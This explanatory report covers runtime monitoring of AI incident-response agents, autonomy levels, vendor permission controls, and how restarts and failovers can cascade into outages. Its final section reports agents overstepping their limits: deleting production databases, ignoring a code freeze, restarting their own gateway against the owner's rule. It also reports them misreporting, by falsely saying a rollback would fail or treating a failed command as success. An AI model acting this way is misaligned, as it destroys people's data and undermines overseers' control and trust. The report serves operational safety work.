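# Runtime monitoring of autonomous incident-response agents in IT operations

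## What incident-response agents do and how much they are allowed to change

An incident-response agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that investigates faults in running software services and proposes or carries out repairs. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft sell such agents to their cloud customers, and Google runs one on its own systems. These agents work in production, the live systems that real users depend on. A good repair can end an outage in minutes, but one based on a false alert or a wrong diagnosis can turn a small fault into a large outage, and the agent can carry it out before anyone has read the proposal. Runtime monitoring means watching an agent's actions and their effects while it works, with a separate process that can stop it. How closely an operator needs to watch depends on how much the agent may change, which varies widely among current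 systems.

### Services, alerts and incidents

A service is a program that runs continuously and answers requests from users or other programs. Companies often build a large application from many small services that call one another over a network and are released separately. The service that sends a request is the caller, and the service that answers it is the callee.

In an imaginary online shop, a gateway receives every request from the public and calls the checkout, catalogue or accounts service. All three identify the shopper by reading from a session cache, a fast store that keeps its contents in memory. The cache answers 95% of these reads, and the other 5% go to the slower session database behind it. Checkout also calls the payments service, which charges the card.

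The shop's engineers have set a service-level objective (SLO), a stated target for a service, such as 99% of checkout requests finishing within two seconds. Monitoring software measures the service and sends an automatic message, called an alert, when a measurement crosses a threshold. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI in operations, defines an incident as an interval in which a service violates such an objective or credibly threatens to. An alert is only evidence of an incident. It can fire when nothing needs repair, and it may point to the wrong service when something does.

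Suppose the payments team ships a release that keeps objects in memory and never frees them. Zhao and colleagues describe how this kind of failure spreads. The program stalls while it tries to reclaim memory, calls to payments slow down, and checkout retries them. The retries add traffic until response times break the SLO, and an alert fires on checkout. The root cause is the payments release, since the survey defines a root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain on which an operator could have acted. But the agent in this example detects that checkout is slow and depends on the session cache, so it makes the plausible but wrong diagnosis that the cache is at fault and proposes restarting it.

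### The common repairs

Remediation is operators' term for any action that changes a running system to end or limit an incident. The simplest is a restart, which stops a program and starts it again. A restart clears leaked memory and stuck connections, along with everything else the program held only in memory. Restarting payments might lower response times for a while, but the same faulty version would leak again. A rollback replaces the new version with the previous one, which would remove the cause of the shop's incident. When releases are frequent, though, a rollback can also remove bug fixes and security patches that arrived in between, as Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues warn in *AI in SRE*, Google's white paper on AI in site reliability engineering (SRE, its discipline of keeping services running).

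Other remediations move work around. Draining a component means moving traffic away from it before changing it, for instance by removing it from the list a load balancer uses to distribute requests. Papapanagiotou and colleagues note that the same drain can be low-risk under normal conditions and high-risk during a regional peak. A failover switches work from a component that looks faulty to a standby, so it depends on judging correctly that the component is faulty and that the standby can carry the load. Scaling adds or removes copies of a service. Adding copies helps when capacity is short, but in the shop, extra copies of checkout would only send more calls to a payments service that already cannot keep up.

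The available repairs depend on the platform. Zhao and colleagues point out that when a cloud provider runs a customer's code as individual functions and hides the underlying machines, the customer generally has no instance to restart and can only change concurrency limits or triggers, or go back to an earlier version.

### From alert to closed incident

An incident-response agent starts work when it receives an alert. *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an AWS set-up in which an alarm sends a notification, and a small function then signs the alarm data and posts it to an address where the agent listens. Google adds a preparatory step in which a read-only system spends about two minutes collecting recent releases, related anomalies and similar past incidents, then attaches the results to the alert with links to the source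 data.

Google's agent, AI Operator, then runs several investigations in parallel. It forms hypotheses about the cause and tests them against logs, the state of production and the dependencies between jobs, guided by examples of how human experts handled similar incidents. In the shop, such an agent could read checkout's logs, follow one slow request through the services it calls, and compare the time of the slowdown with the release history, which would point to payments.

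After AI Operator settles on a cause, it selects a remediation and, depending on the case, either waits for a human to accept it or goes ahead. It then waits for a set period after the action and stops if the alert clears. If the incident continues, it investigates again and looks for another remedy, but its own action has now changed the system it is investigating. When it cannot find the cause, or the case falls outside its safe operating boundaries, it hands the incident to a human with the full history of what it tried. A cleared alert is a weak sign of success, because restarting payments could clear the alert long before anyone removed the leak. Zhao and colleagues count recovery as complete only when the SLO and the queues of waiting work have returned to an acceptable state.

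A fixed script has no such loop and runs the same command whenever its condition holds. An agent, according to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, may respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and scaling in another. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running services in packages called containers, is closer to a script. Its controllers continually compare the actual state with the state that engineers have declared and correct any difference. When a container exits with an error, Kubernetes restarts it whether the cause was a memory leak or a bad configuration file, because its rule doesn't take causes into account. Zhao and colleagues define an agent by its ability to choose its next observation or action based on what the investigation has found so far, not by its fluency in language.

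The drawback of that flexibility is that an agent's choice becomes visible only when the agent makes it, whereas an engineer can read a script in advance and know what it will do. In *AI in SRE*, a shorter article that accompanies the white paper, Malesevic and Heiser state as a principle that Google need not replace operations that classic automation already handles well.

### Google's autonomy levels and AI Operator

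Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade systems by how much of the work is left to the machine. Their scale runs from L0 to L4.

| Level | Monitoring | Investigation | Approval | Execution | Multi-step resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Machine | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| L1, assisted | Machine | Machine | Human | Human | Human |
| L2, partial | Machine | Machine | Human | Machine | Human |
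| L3, high | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Human |
| L4, full | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

The white paper's table assigns monitoring at L0 to the machine, but its text describes all L0 activities as human-driven. This inconsistency matters little because the important boundaries are at higher levels. At L1, the shop's agent could tell an engineer that the session cache looks faulty, and the engineer would decide what to do and type the command. At L2, the agent would prepare the restart and carry it out after an engineer explicitly approved it. At L3, it would restart the cache by itself and might notify someone. An L4 system would also check the effect of the restart, try something else if it failed, and reverse it if it made matters worse, continuing until the service was stable.

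Google treats the step from L2 to L3 as the critical one because, from L3 on, nobody reviews a change before it happens. L3 therefore covers only specific, well-defined scenarios, and Google's action gate, the software between the agent and production, can send a risky L3 request back to a human.

AI Operator currently works at two levels. For critical operations, a human engineer must review and accept its suggestion (L2), and for minor incidents it executes remediations autonomously (L3). The first level is defined by the severity of the action and the second by the severity of the incident, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not say what happens when the two differ. In the shop example, a somewhat slow checkout may count as a minor incident, but fixing it could require restarting a cache that three services share, which is hardly a minor operation. Anyone who copies this arrangement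 would benefit from classifying the action as well as the alert.

The published evidence for the arrangement is also uneven. Google reports measured results for help that stays at L1. In an A/B test, giving engineers a machine-written hypothesis about the cause cut the mean time to mitigate an incident by 10%, and the reduction was roughly 44% for incidents that its automated investigation dashboards support. The white paper reports that AI Operator has run across thousands of incidents, but gives no rate of successful repairs and no count of harmful ones.

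### What the published research systems do

Google is one company with unusual resources. Zhao and colleagues looked more widely, auditing 22 systems built on language models. They graded each system by the strongest behaviour its evaluation tested, regardless of what its designers intended. Fourteen only advise. They summarise, explain or recommend from evidence they are given, and a human acts. Six investigate by choosing their own queries to logs and measurements, but change nothing. Two can write, meaning they can change the running system without a new human decision.

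Nissist works from troubleshooting guides. It executes the actions its predefined tools support and passes the rest to the on-call engineer. Its evaluation was a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS keeps its investigating agents read-only and lets a separate repair agent undo its own actions. Its evidence comes from interactive benchmarks, and its safety guarantee depends on stated conditions, among them that no one else is changing the system at the same time and that undoing an action faithfully restores the earlier state. Neither system's evidence includes a controlled measurement of production outcomes.

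Zhao and colleagues also number their levels L0 to L4, but the numbers do not match Google's, so a claim that an agent has reached "L4" is ambiguous unless the scale is named. Their advisers (L1) and read-only investigators (L2) would both fall under Google's L1. Their L3, a system that executes a change after explicit approval, corresponds to Google's L2. Their L4, which covers pre-approved, reversible actions within fixed limits, is closer to Google's L3 than to its L4.

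The survey places none of its 22 systems at the supervised execution level, where the agent acts after a human approves. Yet AI Operator handles critical operations this way, and the arrangement is normal in commercial products. The difference is partly due to how the survey selected systems. It covers research papers with a reported evaluation or design framework, excludes claims that appear only in marketing, and does not list AI Operator or the AWS and Microsoft agents. Even so, buyers will find few tests of the approval arrangement in this literature.

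### What commercial agents may do by default

AWS (2026) made its DevOps Agent generally available on 31 March 2026 as a tool for investigating incidents. According to AWS, the agent responds to an alert or support ticket by looking for the cause, then provides a plan with specific actions to resolve the incident, check that the fix worked and revert the changes if necessary. In security guidance published before the product had any write functions, AWS tells customers to grant only the read permissions that an investigation needs. AWS also cites reports from preview customers and partners of up to 94% accuracy in finding root causes. This is a vendor's figure, and even at that rate about one diagnosis in seventeen would be wrong.

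AWS's DevOps agent gained write access on 25 August 2026. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, found it unconfigured by default. A customer has to register a role with permission to make changes and then switch the function on. An operator must still approve every change, and the description of the ready-made permissions in AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* likewise refers to "operator-approved mutations". The ready-made role excludes little beyond services that manage identities and credentials. AWS documentation quoted by Takayama calls these permissions a ceiling. For each approved change, the agent receives temporary credentials that cover only that operation, and only if the operation is on a list that AWS maintains. The agent refuses to delete resources or alter the boundaries on its own permissions, even with operator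 approval.

Takayama tried this on two deliberately broken test systems. In one, a missing firewall rule cut off a database. The agent drafted a plan to restore the rule but could not carry it out. The role permitted the operation, but it was not on AWS's list. In the other, a network route was missing. Takayama pressed the approval button, the agent added the route, and the application recovered. These were prepared demonstrations with known faults, so they confirm how the controls behave but are little evidence of how well the agent diagnoses faults. AWS has since announced a successor, Ops Agent, and MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* reports that it is generally available. The settings described above are DevOps Agent's.

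Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent leaves more of the choice to the customer. Microsoft's *Run modes* explains that a run mode determines whether the agent asks before it acts, while permissions determine which resources it can reach. In Review mode, the agent proposes actions for a human to approve, and Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* reserves that approval for administrators. In Autonomous mode, the agent acts without waiting for approval. Microsoft offers two permission levels. At the Privileged level, the agent has the rights to make changes itself. At the Reader level, it must temporarily use a user's own rights to repair anything, and Microsoft notes that it must request an administrator's authorisation to do so even when an incident has triggered it to respond autonomously.

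*Run Modes*, a page on a demonstration site for the product, lists Review as the default. The site is not Microsoft's own documentation, so customers should check the setting. Microsoft advises Review for production incidents and Autonomous for incidents in test environments. It also suggests that customers spend two to four weeks in Review before switching any trigger to Autonomous, and then switch only triggers whose proposals they have consistently approved.

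The larger difference between the products is how far a customer can loosen their restrictions. AWS requires approval for each change and keeps its own list of permitted operations. Microsoft lets the customer turn approval off and states that the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that its permissions allow. In the shop, DevOps Agent could restart the session cache only if AWS supported that operation and an operator had approved it. An Azure agent with Privileged permissions in Autonomous mode could misdiagnose the problem and restart the cache without approval.

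## How a restart or failover can make an outage larger

Suppose the shop's agent restarts the session cache without approval. The fault is in payments, so the restart cannot fix checkout, but it can still do harm. A restart or failover removes capacity from a system that may already be short of it, and the surrounding services react in ways that add work.

### Interrupted requests and retries

When a program stops, it drops the requests it is working on, and new requests fail until it is ready again. *Microreboot* (Candea, Kawamoto et al., 2004), a paper proposing smaller restarts, measured this loss on a test auction site with 500 simulated users. Restarting the whole server process took about 19 seconds and caused an average of 3,917 requests to fail. Some failed after the server was back, because the restart had erased users' sessions, which the process kept in its own memory. A restart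 can also erase recent writes that a program holds in memory and has not yet saved to disk.

Callers typically wait for a set time, the timeout, and then try again. This works well for a brief glitch, but every retry sends another request to a component in trouble, and retries multiply when several layers make them. Suppose the shopper's app tries up to three times to reach the gateway, the gateway tries up to three times to reach checkout for each request it receives, and checkout likewise tries up to three times to read the session database. One tap can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls to the database. The total reaches 27 only when every attempt fails, so retries add the most load when the database can least handle it.

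*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of retries on a database running on three servers. The client waited three seconds for each reply and retried up to four times. The researchers cut the main server's processor capacity for a few seconds, restored it, and checked whether the database recovered.

| Processor capacity removed | Duration | Normal load (requests per second) | Result |
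|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that failed, attempts rose to about 20,000 per second and successful requests fell to about 600, even though the server had regained its full processor capacity. One extra second of slowdown was enough to cause the failure. A smooth restart last week is therefore weak evidence that the same restart is safe today, because traffic may be higher or the program may be slower to start.

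### An emptied cache

Just after a restart, the shop's session cache is empty, so the session database receives all the reads instead of its usual 5%, which is 20 times its normal load. Suppose the three services together make 10,000 session reads per second. The database normally receives 500 of them and can handle 1,500, three times that. After the restart it receives all 10,000, nearly seven times its limit, even before any retries.

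The cache may not refill quickly. In a common arrangement, a service that finds nothing in the cache reads the database and then caches the answer. If the database is so slow that the service gives up first, nothing is cached and the next reader has to go to the database too. Huang and colleagues reproduced this with a web application, a database of 34.6 million entries and a one-gigabyte cache. They deleted the most popular cached entries and gave the system an hour to recover. At low request rates it recovered even from an empty cache, but the higher the rate, the smaller the loss that prevented recovery within the hour. Lengthening the timeout from one second to two made the system less prone to this failure but delayed the detection of failed requests.

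At the same request rate, a system whose cache answered about 95% of reads (its hit rate) survived larger losses than one with a hit rate of about 80%, because most of its reads were for a few very popular entries, which the cache regained quickly. But the higher hit rate also let the system run at request rates far beyond what the database could handle alone.

In the shop, only checkout was slow before the restart. Afterwards, the catalogue and accounts services are slow or failing too, because they read from the same cache. Payments is still leaking memory. When the agent investigates again, it finds that the session database, which was healthy a few minutes earlier, is overloaded. If it mistakes this newest symptom for the cause, it may restart the database next.

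### Returning clients and overloaded replicas

A restart disconnects every client at once, so clients that first connected at different times of day all try to reconnect together. If 20,000 clients return to a service that can accept 500 new connections per second, the last of them waits 40 seconds. With a timeout of ten seconds, 15,000 of them time out and try again. Engineers usually program clients to wait a random time before reconnecting, which spreads out the load.

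Servers can overload one another in a similar way when they check whether their neighbours are alive. Huang and colleagues describe a 2014 outage of Amazon's SimpleDB database service that began with a power loss. A short timeout on these checks helped start and sustain the overload. A longer timeout would have reduced the number of messages and given slow servers more time to answer.

Restarting only one copy of a service avoids a complete interruption, but the other copies have to take over its share of the load. If N copies each use a fraction u of their capacity, removing one raises the others to u × N ÷ (N − 1). Four copies at 60% become three at 80%, which is tolerable, but four copies at 80% become three at 107%, which is more than they can handle. Candea and colleagues tested this at double their normal load by moving users away from a faulty server while it restarted. In a cluster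 of two servers, 3,227 requests took longer than eight seconds, compared with nine requests in a cluster of eight servers.

A returning copy may also depend on other servers to catch up. Huang and colleagues describe a 2017 failure of Cassandra, a database spread over many servers, that started with a rolling restart, in which operators restart servers one after another. To catch up on the writes it had missed, each returning server depended on neighbours that were already carrying extra load. The operators had to switch off a feature before the servers could rejoin.

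### Overload that outlasts its cause

Bronson and colleagues gave these self-sustaining overloads a common name and a three-state framework in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). In a metastable failure, a trigger overloads a system, and a feedback loop such as retries keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. A stable system recovers by itself once a temporary overload ends. A vulnerable system works normally, but a large enough trigger can tip it into the third state, in which it is permanently overloaded and does very little useful work. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper on his blog but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research have long known about such problems.

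Huang and colleagues derive a boundary for the stable state:

C_stable = C_norm ÷ (w_L × w_C)

C_norm is the system's normal capacity, w_L is the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. At any normal load below C_stable, the system recovers once the trigger is gone. With a full cache, only one session read in 20 reaches the shop's database, so the database's capacity of 1,500 reads per second supports 30,000 session reads per second. An empty cache divides that capacity by 20, which puts C_stable at 1,500. If the services also make up to three attempts at each read, C_stable falls to 500. The shop's normal load of 10,000 is only a third of its normal capacity, but it is far inside the vulnerable range, where recovery is not guaranteed. Whether the shop fails there depends on how large the trigger is and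 how long it lasts.

Many companies accept this because the alternative is to pay for a database that can manage without its cache. Charapko (2024), who co-wrote both studies, says in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that avoiding the vulnerable state is sometimes impossible. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models, simulations and emulated services to predict when a service is vulnerable. A company could use such predictions to set the load above which its agent must not restart the cache.

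Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures. They found 21 and added one from inside Twitter. At least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were metastable. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in the public reports, and the most common duration was four to ten hours, although one outage at IBM lasted more than three days. Companies tend to publish reports on their worst incidents, and the researchers had to use their judgement where a report lacked detail. The study is therefore good evidence that metastable failures matter among severe outages, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary restart causes one.

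Removing the trigger does not end such a failure, so an agent cannot rely on reversing an action that made matters worse. If a restart empties a cache, the agent cannot restore the contents, and another restart would discard whatever the cache had collected since. In more than half of the public cases, operators had to shed load, which means refusing or slowing part of the traffic until the system can cope. They can also add capacity or limit retries. If each request is retried at most twice, a layer can at most triple its work.

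### GitHub's outage of October 2018

Failover is more dangerous when the component holds data, as GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) shows. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, kept its records in groups of databases. In each group, one server, the primary, accepted all writes and copied them to replicas, which answered most reads. A program called Orchestrator managed the groups and could make a replica the new primary if the old one seemed to have failed.

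At 22:52 UTC on 21 October, maintenance work on network equipment cut off GitHub's main data centre on the US East Coast. The connection returned after 43 seconds. By then, the copies of Orchestrator on the West Coast and in a public cloud, which could still reach each other, had formed a majority and begun promoting West Coast databases to primaries. When the connection returned, GitHub's applications started writing to the new primaries. But the old primaries on the East Coast held several seconds of writes that had never reached the West Coast. Each side now had data the other lacked, so GitHub could not safely switch back.

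Alerts began within two minutes, and by 23:02 engineers knew that the databases were arranged unexpectedly. While they worked out how to respond, the West Coast databases took in more than 30 minutes of new writes. Applications on the East Coast had to send most database calls across the country and could not work properly with the delay. The engineers decided to protect the data even if that meant a longer outage. They kept the new primaries, paused website builds and the automatic notifications that GitHub sends to other systems, and began restoring the East Coast databases from backups. Some backups held terabytes, so restoring them took hours.

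All the primaries were back on the East Coast at 11:12 the next day, but dozens of replicas were hours behind, and they fell further behind as people in Europe and the United States started work. Extra replicas spread the load and let the others catch up by 16:24. GitHub then had more than five million notifications and 80,000 website builds waiting. Its software dropped about 200,000 notifications that had passed their time limit before engineers noticed and extended the limit. The incident ended at 23:03 after 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the network break.

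Orchestrator's configuration allowed the failover even though GitHub's applications could not work with a primary on the other coast, so a check on Orchestrator's permissions would not have stopped it. GitHub's first technical remedy was to forbid promotions across regions. Waiting a minute before acting would probably have avoided the failover, but it would also lengthen every outage in which a primary really had failed. Few writes were stranded, only 954 in one of the busiest groups. An agent about to order a failover should therefore check how many writes the standby lacks and whether the callers can work with a primary in the standby's location.

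### Controllers that work against each other

A company that installs an incident-response agent usually has other automatic controllers already. If the agent stops a faulty copy of the payments service, Kubernetes starts a replacement, because the company's engineers have declared how many copies should run. An autoscaler also changes the number of copies as the load changes. For example, the agent might remove two copies of the checkout service to reduce the calls to payments. Response times at checkout then rise, so the autoscaler adds two copies. Calls to payments rise again, and the agent removes the copies again. Each controller is correcting a deviation from its target, but together they keep the shop unstable. Every new copy also starts with new connections and empty memory.

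A single collision between two repairs can also do damage. An agent might drain one of two copies of the accounts service just as a separate maintenance job restarts the other. *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) uses "conflict keys" to prevent such collisions. Each proposed repair lists the resources it will touch. Repairs that share a resource run one after another, while others can run together. Just before a repair takes effect, the system checks again that the repair's assumptions still hold.

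This protects only against repairs that go through the same system. An autoscaler with its own access to production could still interfere. The safety guarantee of the research system STRATUS also assumes that no other person or program is making changes. Before giving an agent write access, an operator therefore needs a list of the controllers already running and a rule for what each may change.

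### Lost evidence

A restart also deletes what the program held in memory, which may be the best evidence of the fault. In the shop, restarting payments destroys the unreleased objects that prove there is a leak. Measurements stored elsewhere would still show that memory use had been growing, but not which objects were responsible. An agent that restarts payments every night could hide the fault for weeks. To avoid endless restarts, Candea and colleagues had their automatic recovery program call a human when the same failure pattern kept coming back. A similar rule could bring the leak to an engineer's attention.

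Engineers can save the program's memory before a restart. They can also remove the faulty copy of the program from traffic and leave it running for inspection while a fresh one takes over. Saving the memory delays the repair, and keeping the faulty copy uses spare capacity. In one of Candea and colleagues' tests, 102 requests failed in the first second of waiting to restart a faulty component, whereas restarting just that component caused 78 failures on average. The researchers note that operators of large services usually restore service first and diagnose later.

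That comparison leaves out the harm done by the next incident. Huang and colleagues report that similar overloads came back many times at Twitter. Engineers treated whichever symptom they had noticed, by speeding up other services, changing memory settings or adding servers. The researchers identified the feedback loop by comparing queue length with the time the program spent reclaiming memory, which they could do because Twitter's monitoring had kept both records.

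### Why restarting is still often right

In the same Twitter case, a restart ended the outage. During a load test, long queues filled the service's memory, so the program spent more time reclaiming memory, which slowed requests and made the queues longer. Operators shed load until traffic returned to its pre-test level, but the success rate stayed below its SLO until they restarted the service.

Candea and colleagues argue that restarting a program can cure a fault that nobody understands. A restart reliably frees leaked memory and other resources, does not depend on the faulty program working correctly, and returns the program to its starting state, which engineers have usually tested best. Restarting is therefore valuable when the alternative is to wait for a diagnosis during an outage.

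They proposed the microreboot, which restarts one component inside a running application and leaves the rest working. On their auction site, restarting a component or a group of linked components took under a second, and the average number of failed requests fell from 3,917 to 78. They injected 26 kinds of fault, including deadlocks, memory leaks and corrupted data, and judged component restarts effective against 19. Some of those still left wrong data that someone had to repair by hand. Their recovery program tried the smallest restart first, moved to larger ones if the fault persisted, and finally called an administrator.

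False positives also matter less when each restart causes few failed requests. At 78 failed requests per microreboot, 49 needless microreboots followed by one useful one would cause 3,900 failures, slightly fewer than a single full restart. So even if 98% of the alerts were false, microreboots would do less damage than full restarts with perfect detection. The calculation holds for the test site and assumes that the microreboot works when there is a fault to cure. It also counts only failed requests, so it would badly understate the harm from a restart that empties a cache or a failover that splits data.

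Restarting smaller pieces gives these results only if the software is designed for it. Candea and colleagues required components that are well isolated from one another and keep all important data in separate stores. Callers must also be able to repeat an interrupted request safely, without, for example, charging a card twice. Bindschaedler argues that modern microservices are often not well isolated, because they have many dependencies on one another, which change while the system runs. In traces from the Chinese company Alibaba, the median restart could affect eight services.

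The two restarts that the shop's agent might propose differ on these conditions. Restarting payments one copy at a time is a reasonable stopgap if the remaining copies can carry the load, interrupted charges are safe to repeat, and someone first saves the memory of one copy. Restarting the session cache is much harder to justify, because the cache is useful only for what it holds in memory, and three services depend on it.

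## Recorded cases of AI agents damaging running systems

The shop's agent is imaginary, and few real agents like it appear in public accounts of failures. Most known cases involve coding agents (AI systems that write and change software for a developer) that also had access to live systems or data. Several of these agents were trying to repair something, and an incident-response agent could make the same mistakes.

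### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

The closest public case to a harmful incident response happened inside AWS in mid-December 2025, when engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use to examine their AWS spending. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an agent "resolve an issue without intervention". Amazon did not publish its post-mortem, so outsiders do not know what the issue was, what evidence the agent had or what it failed to check.

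By default, Kiro requests authorisation before it acts. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Employees said that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

In a public reply, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, which it classed as user error and not an AI failure. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It also said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The misconfigured role explains why the deletion was possible but not why the agent chose it as a repair, which Amazon did not address in its reply.

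Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that the new safeguards cast doubt on the claim of user error, although requiring a second reviewer is an equally natural response to human error.

The two sides also disagree about an earlier disruption, which three employees linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon told the Financial Times that "both instances" were user error and that the earlier one did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. In its public reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the earlier disruption stayed internal, but Amazon has not published enough information to check this.

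### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its systems. The company's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent came across mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

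The deletion required an access token, which works like a password for programs. The agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete production data. Railway's programming interface required no confirmation, and in nine seconds one request deleted the production database and the backups in the same volume.

The agent had not checked whether the volume belonged only to staging. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model's later explanation is new text generated in response to a question, so it is weak evidence of why the model acted. The deletion request and the missing data are better evidence of what happened.

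The next morning, renters arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped his customers reconstruct the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails. When he published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered it. Abdelwahab writes for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery.

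Crane and Railway disagree about how much protection was available. Crane says every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes Railway did not make the choice obvious. Crane dismisses backups kept in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps copies at another site, and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable. Neither disputes that the agent's request took effect immediately, though Railway's dashboard would have delayed the same deletion for 48 hours. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the delay now also covers requests like the agent's.

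Another Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* having asked Railway's own agent to analyse a connection error. According to the post, the agent deleted the database and its disk, which held about 400 MB of production backups, and set up an empty replacement. This case is closer to incident response than the PocketOS case because it began with a diagnosis, but the only source is one unverified forum post. The post also conflicts with Abdelwahab's statement that Railway's agent holds all destructive operations for the user to review.

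### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing in production should change. Fortune (2025) reports, based on Lemkin's posts, that the agent still ran commands without approval and deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

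The agent later said it had acted after database queries came back empty. An empty result can mean that the data is missing, that the query was wrong, or that it went to the wrong database. No published evidence shows that the agent checked which was true. It then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He tried to recover the data anyway and succeeded, but if he had believed the agent, the loss could have been permanent.

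Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent in development had deleted production data and wrote that this should never be possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones. According to NDTV, Masad also offered Lemkin a refund and promised a post-mortem. The freeze had evidently been only an instruction, since nothing stopped the agent's commands from reaching the database.

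### An agent that restarted its own service

Only one of these cases centres on a restart. It comes from a personal report from March 2026, a post-mortem written in the agent's voice at a small company. No outside party has confirmed the report.

The agent communicated through a gateway, a program that linked it to the chat services Discord and Telegram. The owner was supposed to decide when to restart the gateway, but at 02:01 the agent restarted it during a scheduled task that no one was watching. At 02:37, a nightly update brought in 1,266 code changes. The update script lacked permission to restart the gateway, so the old program kept running after the new code was on disk. Errors accumulated for almost eight hours without anyone noticing.

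At 10:18, the gateway restarted into the new version, which checked more strictly for duplicate copies of itself. Each new copy found another one running and killed it, and the operating system's service manager then restarted the killed copy. This happened about 60 times in 31 minutes. Every restart sent registration requests to the chat services, until Telegram limited the agent's access for about 20 minutes. The owner noticed at 10:49 that the agent was offline, and by 11:20 a single clean copy was running.

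The post-mortem traces the outage to the agent's restart at 02:01, but its timeline gives little support for that. The update would have arrived at 02:37 even without the restart, and the loop came from two controllers with incompatible rules. The agent broke a rule, which is a reason to restrict its permissions, but it may not have caused the outage.

### Permissions, beliefs and dependencies

Three causes recur in these cases. An agent may have permission to do more than its task requires. It may be wrong about its environment, such as which database it is connected to. Or it may be right about the component it is working on but fail to check what else is attached to it.

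| Case | Excessive permission | Wrong belief | Unchecked dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Cost Explorer | Role broader than intended | Not published | Not published |
| PocketOS | Token for managing domains could delete databases | Deletion would affect only staging | Backups shared the volume |
| Replit | Development agent could change production | Rollback would not work | None reported |
| Self-restart | Agent could restart its own gateway | Restart was harmless | Pending update and a second controller |

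Excessive permissions are the easiest cause to establish after an incident, because they are visible in the settings. Narrower permissions would have prevented the PocketOS deletion regardless of the agent's reasoning. Permissions can't be narrowed as much for incident-response agents, because they need to change systems to repair them.

Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, describes a case in which a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked, and its move commands destroyed the files one by one. It then listed the original folder and treated the empty folder as confirmation that the move had succeeded. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may need controls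 outside the agent, because the error that caused the damage can also spoil the repair. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, a Russian trade-press report, describes a more direct error, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.

An AI tool's mistake can also reach production through a person who follows its advice. Amazon's retail website had several outages in one week of March 2026. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes one that blocked checkout for six hours, and refers to internal documents that linked a "trend of incidents" to changes made with AI assistance. Amazon says that the incidents were unrelated and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. *Amazon puts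 humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) presents the company as increasing human control in response, but Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

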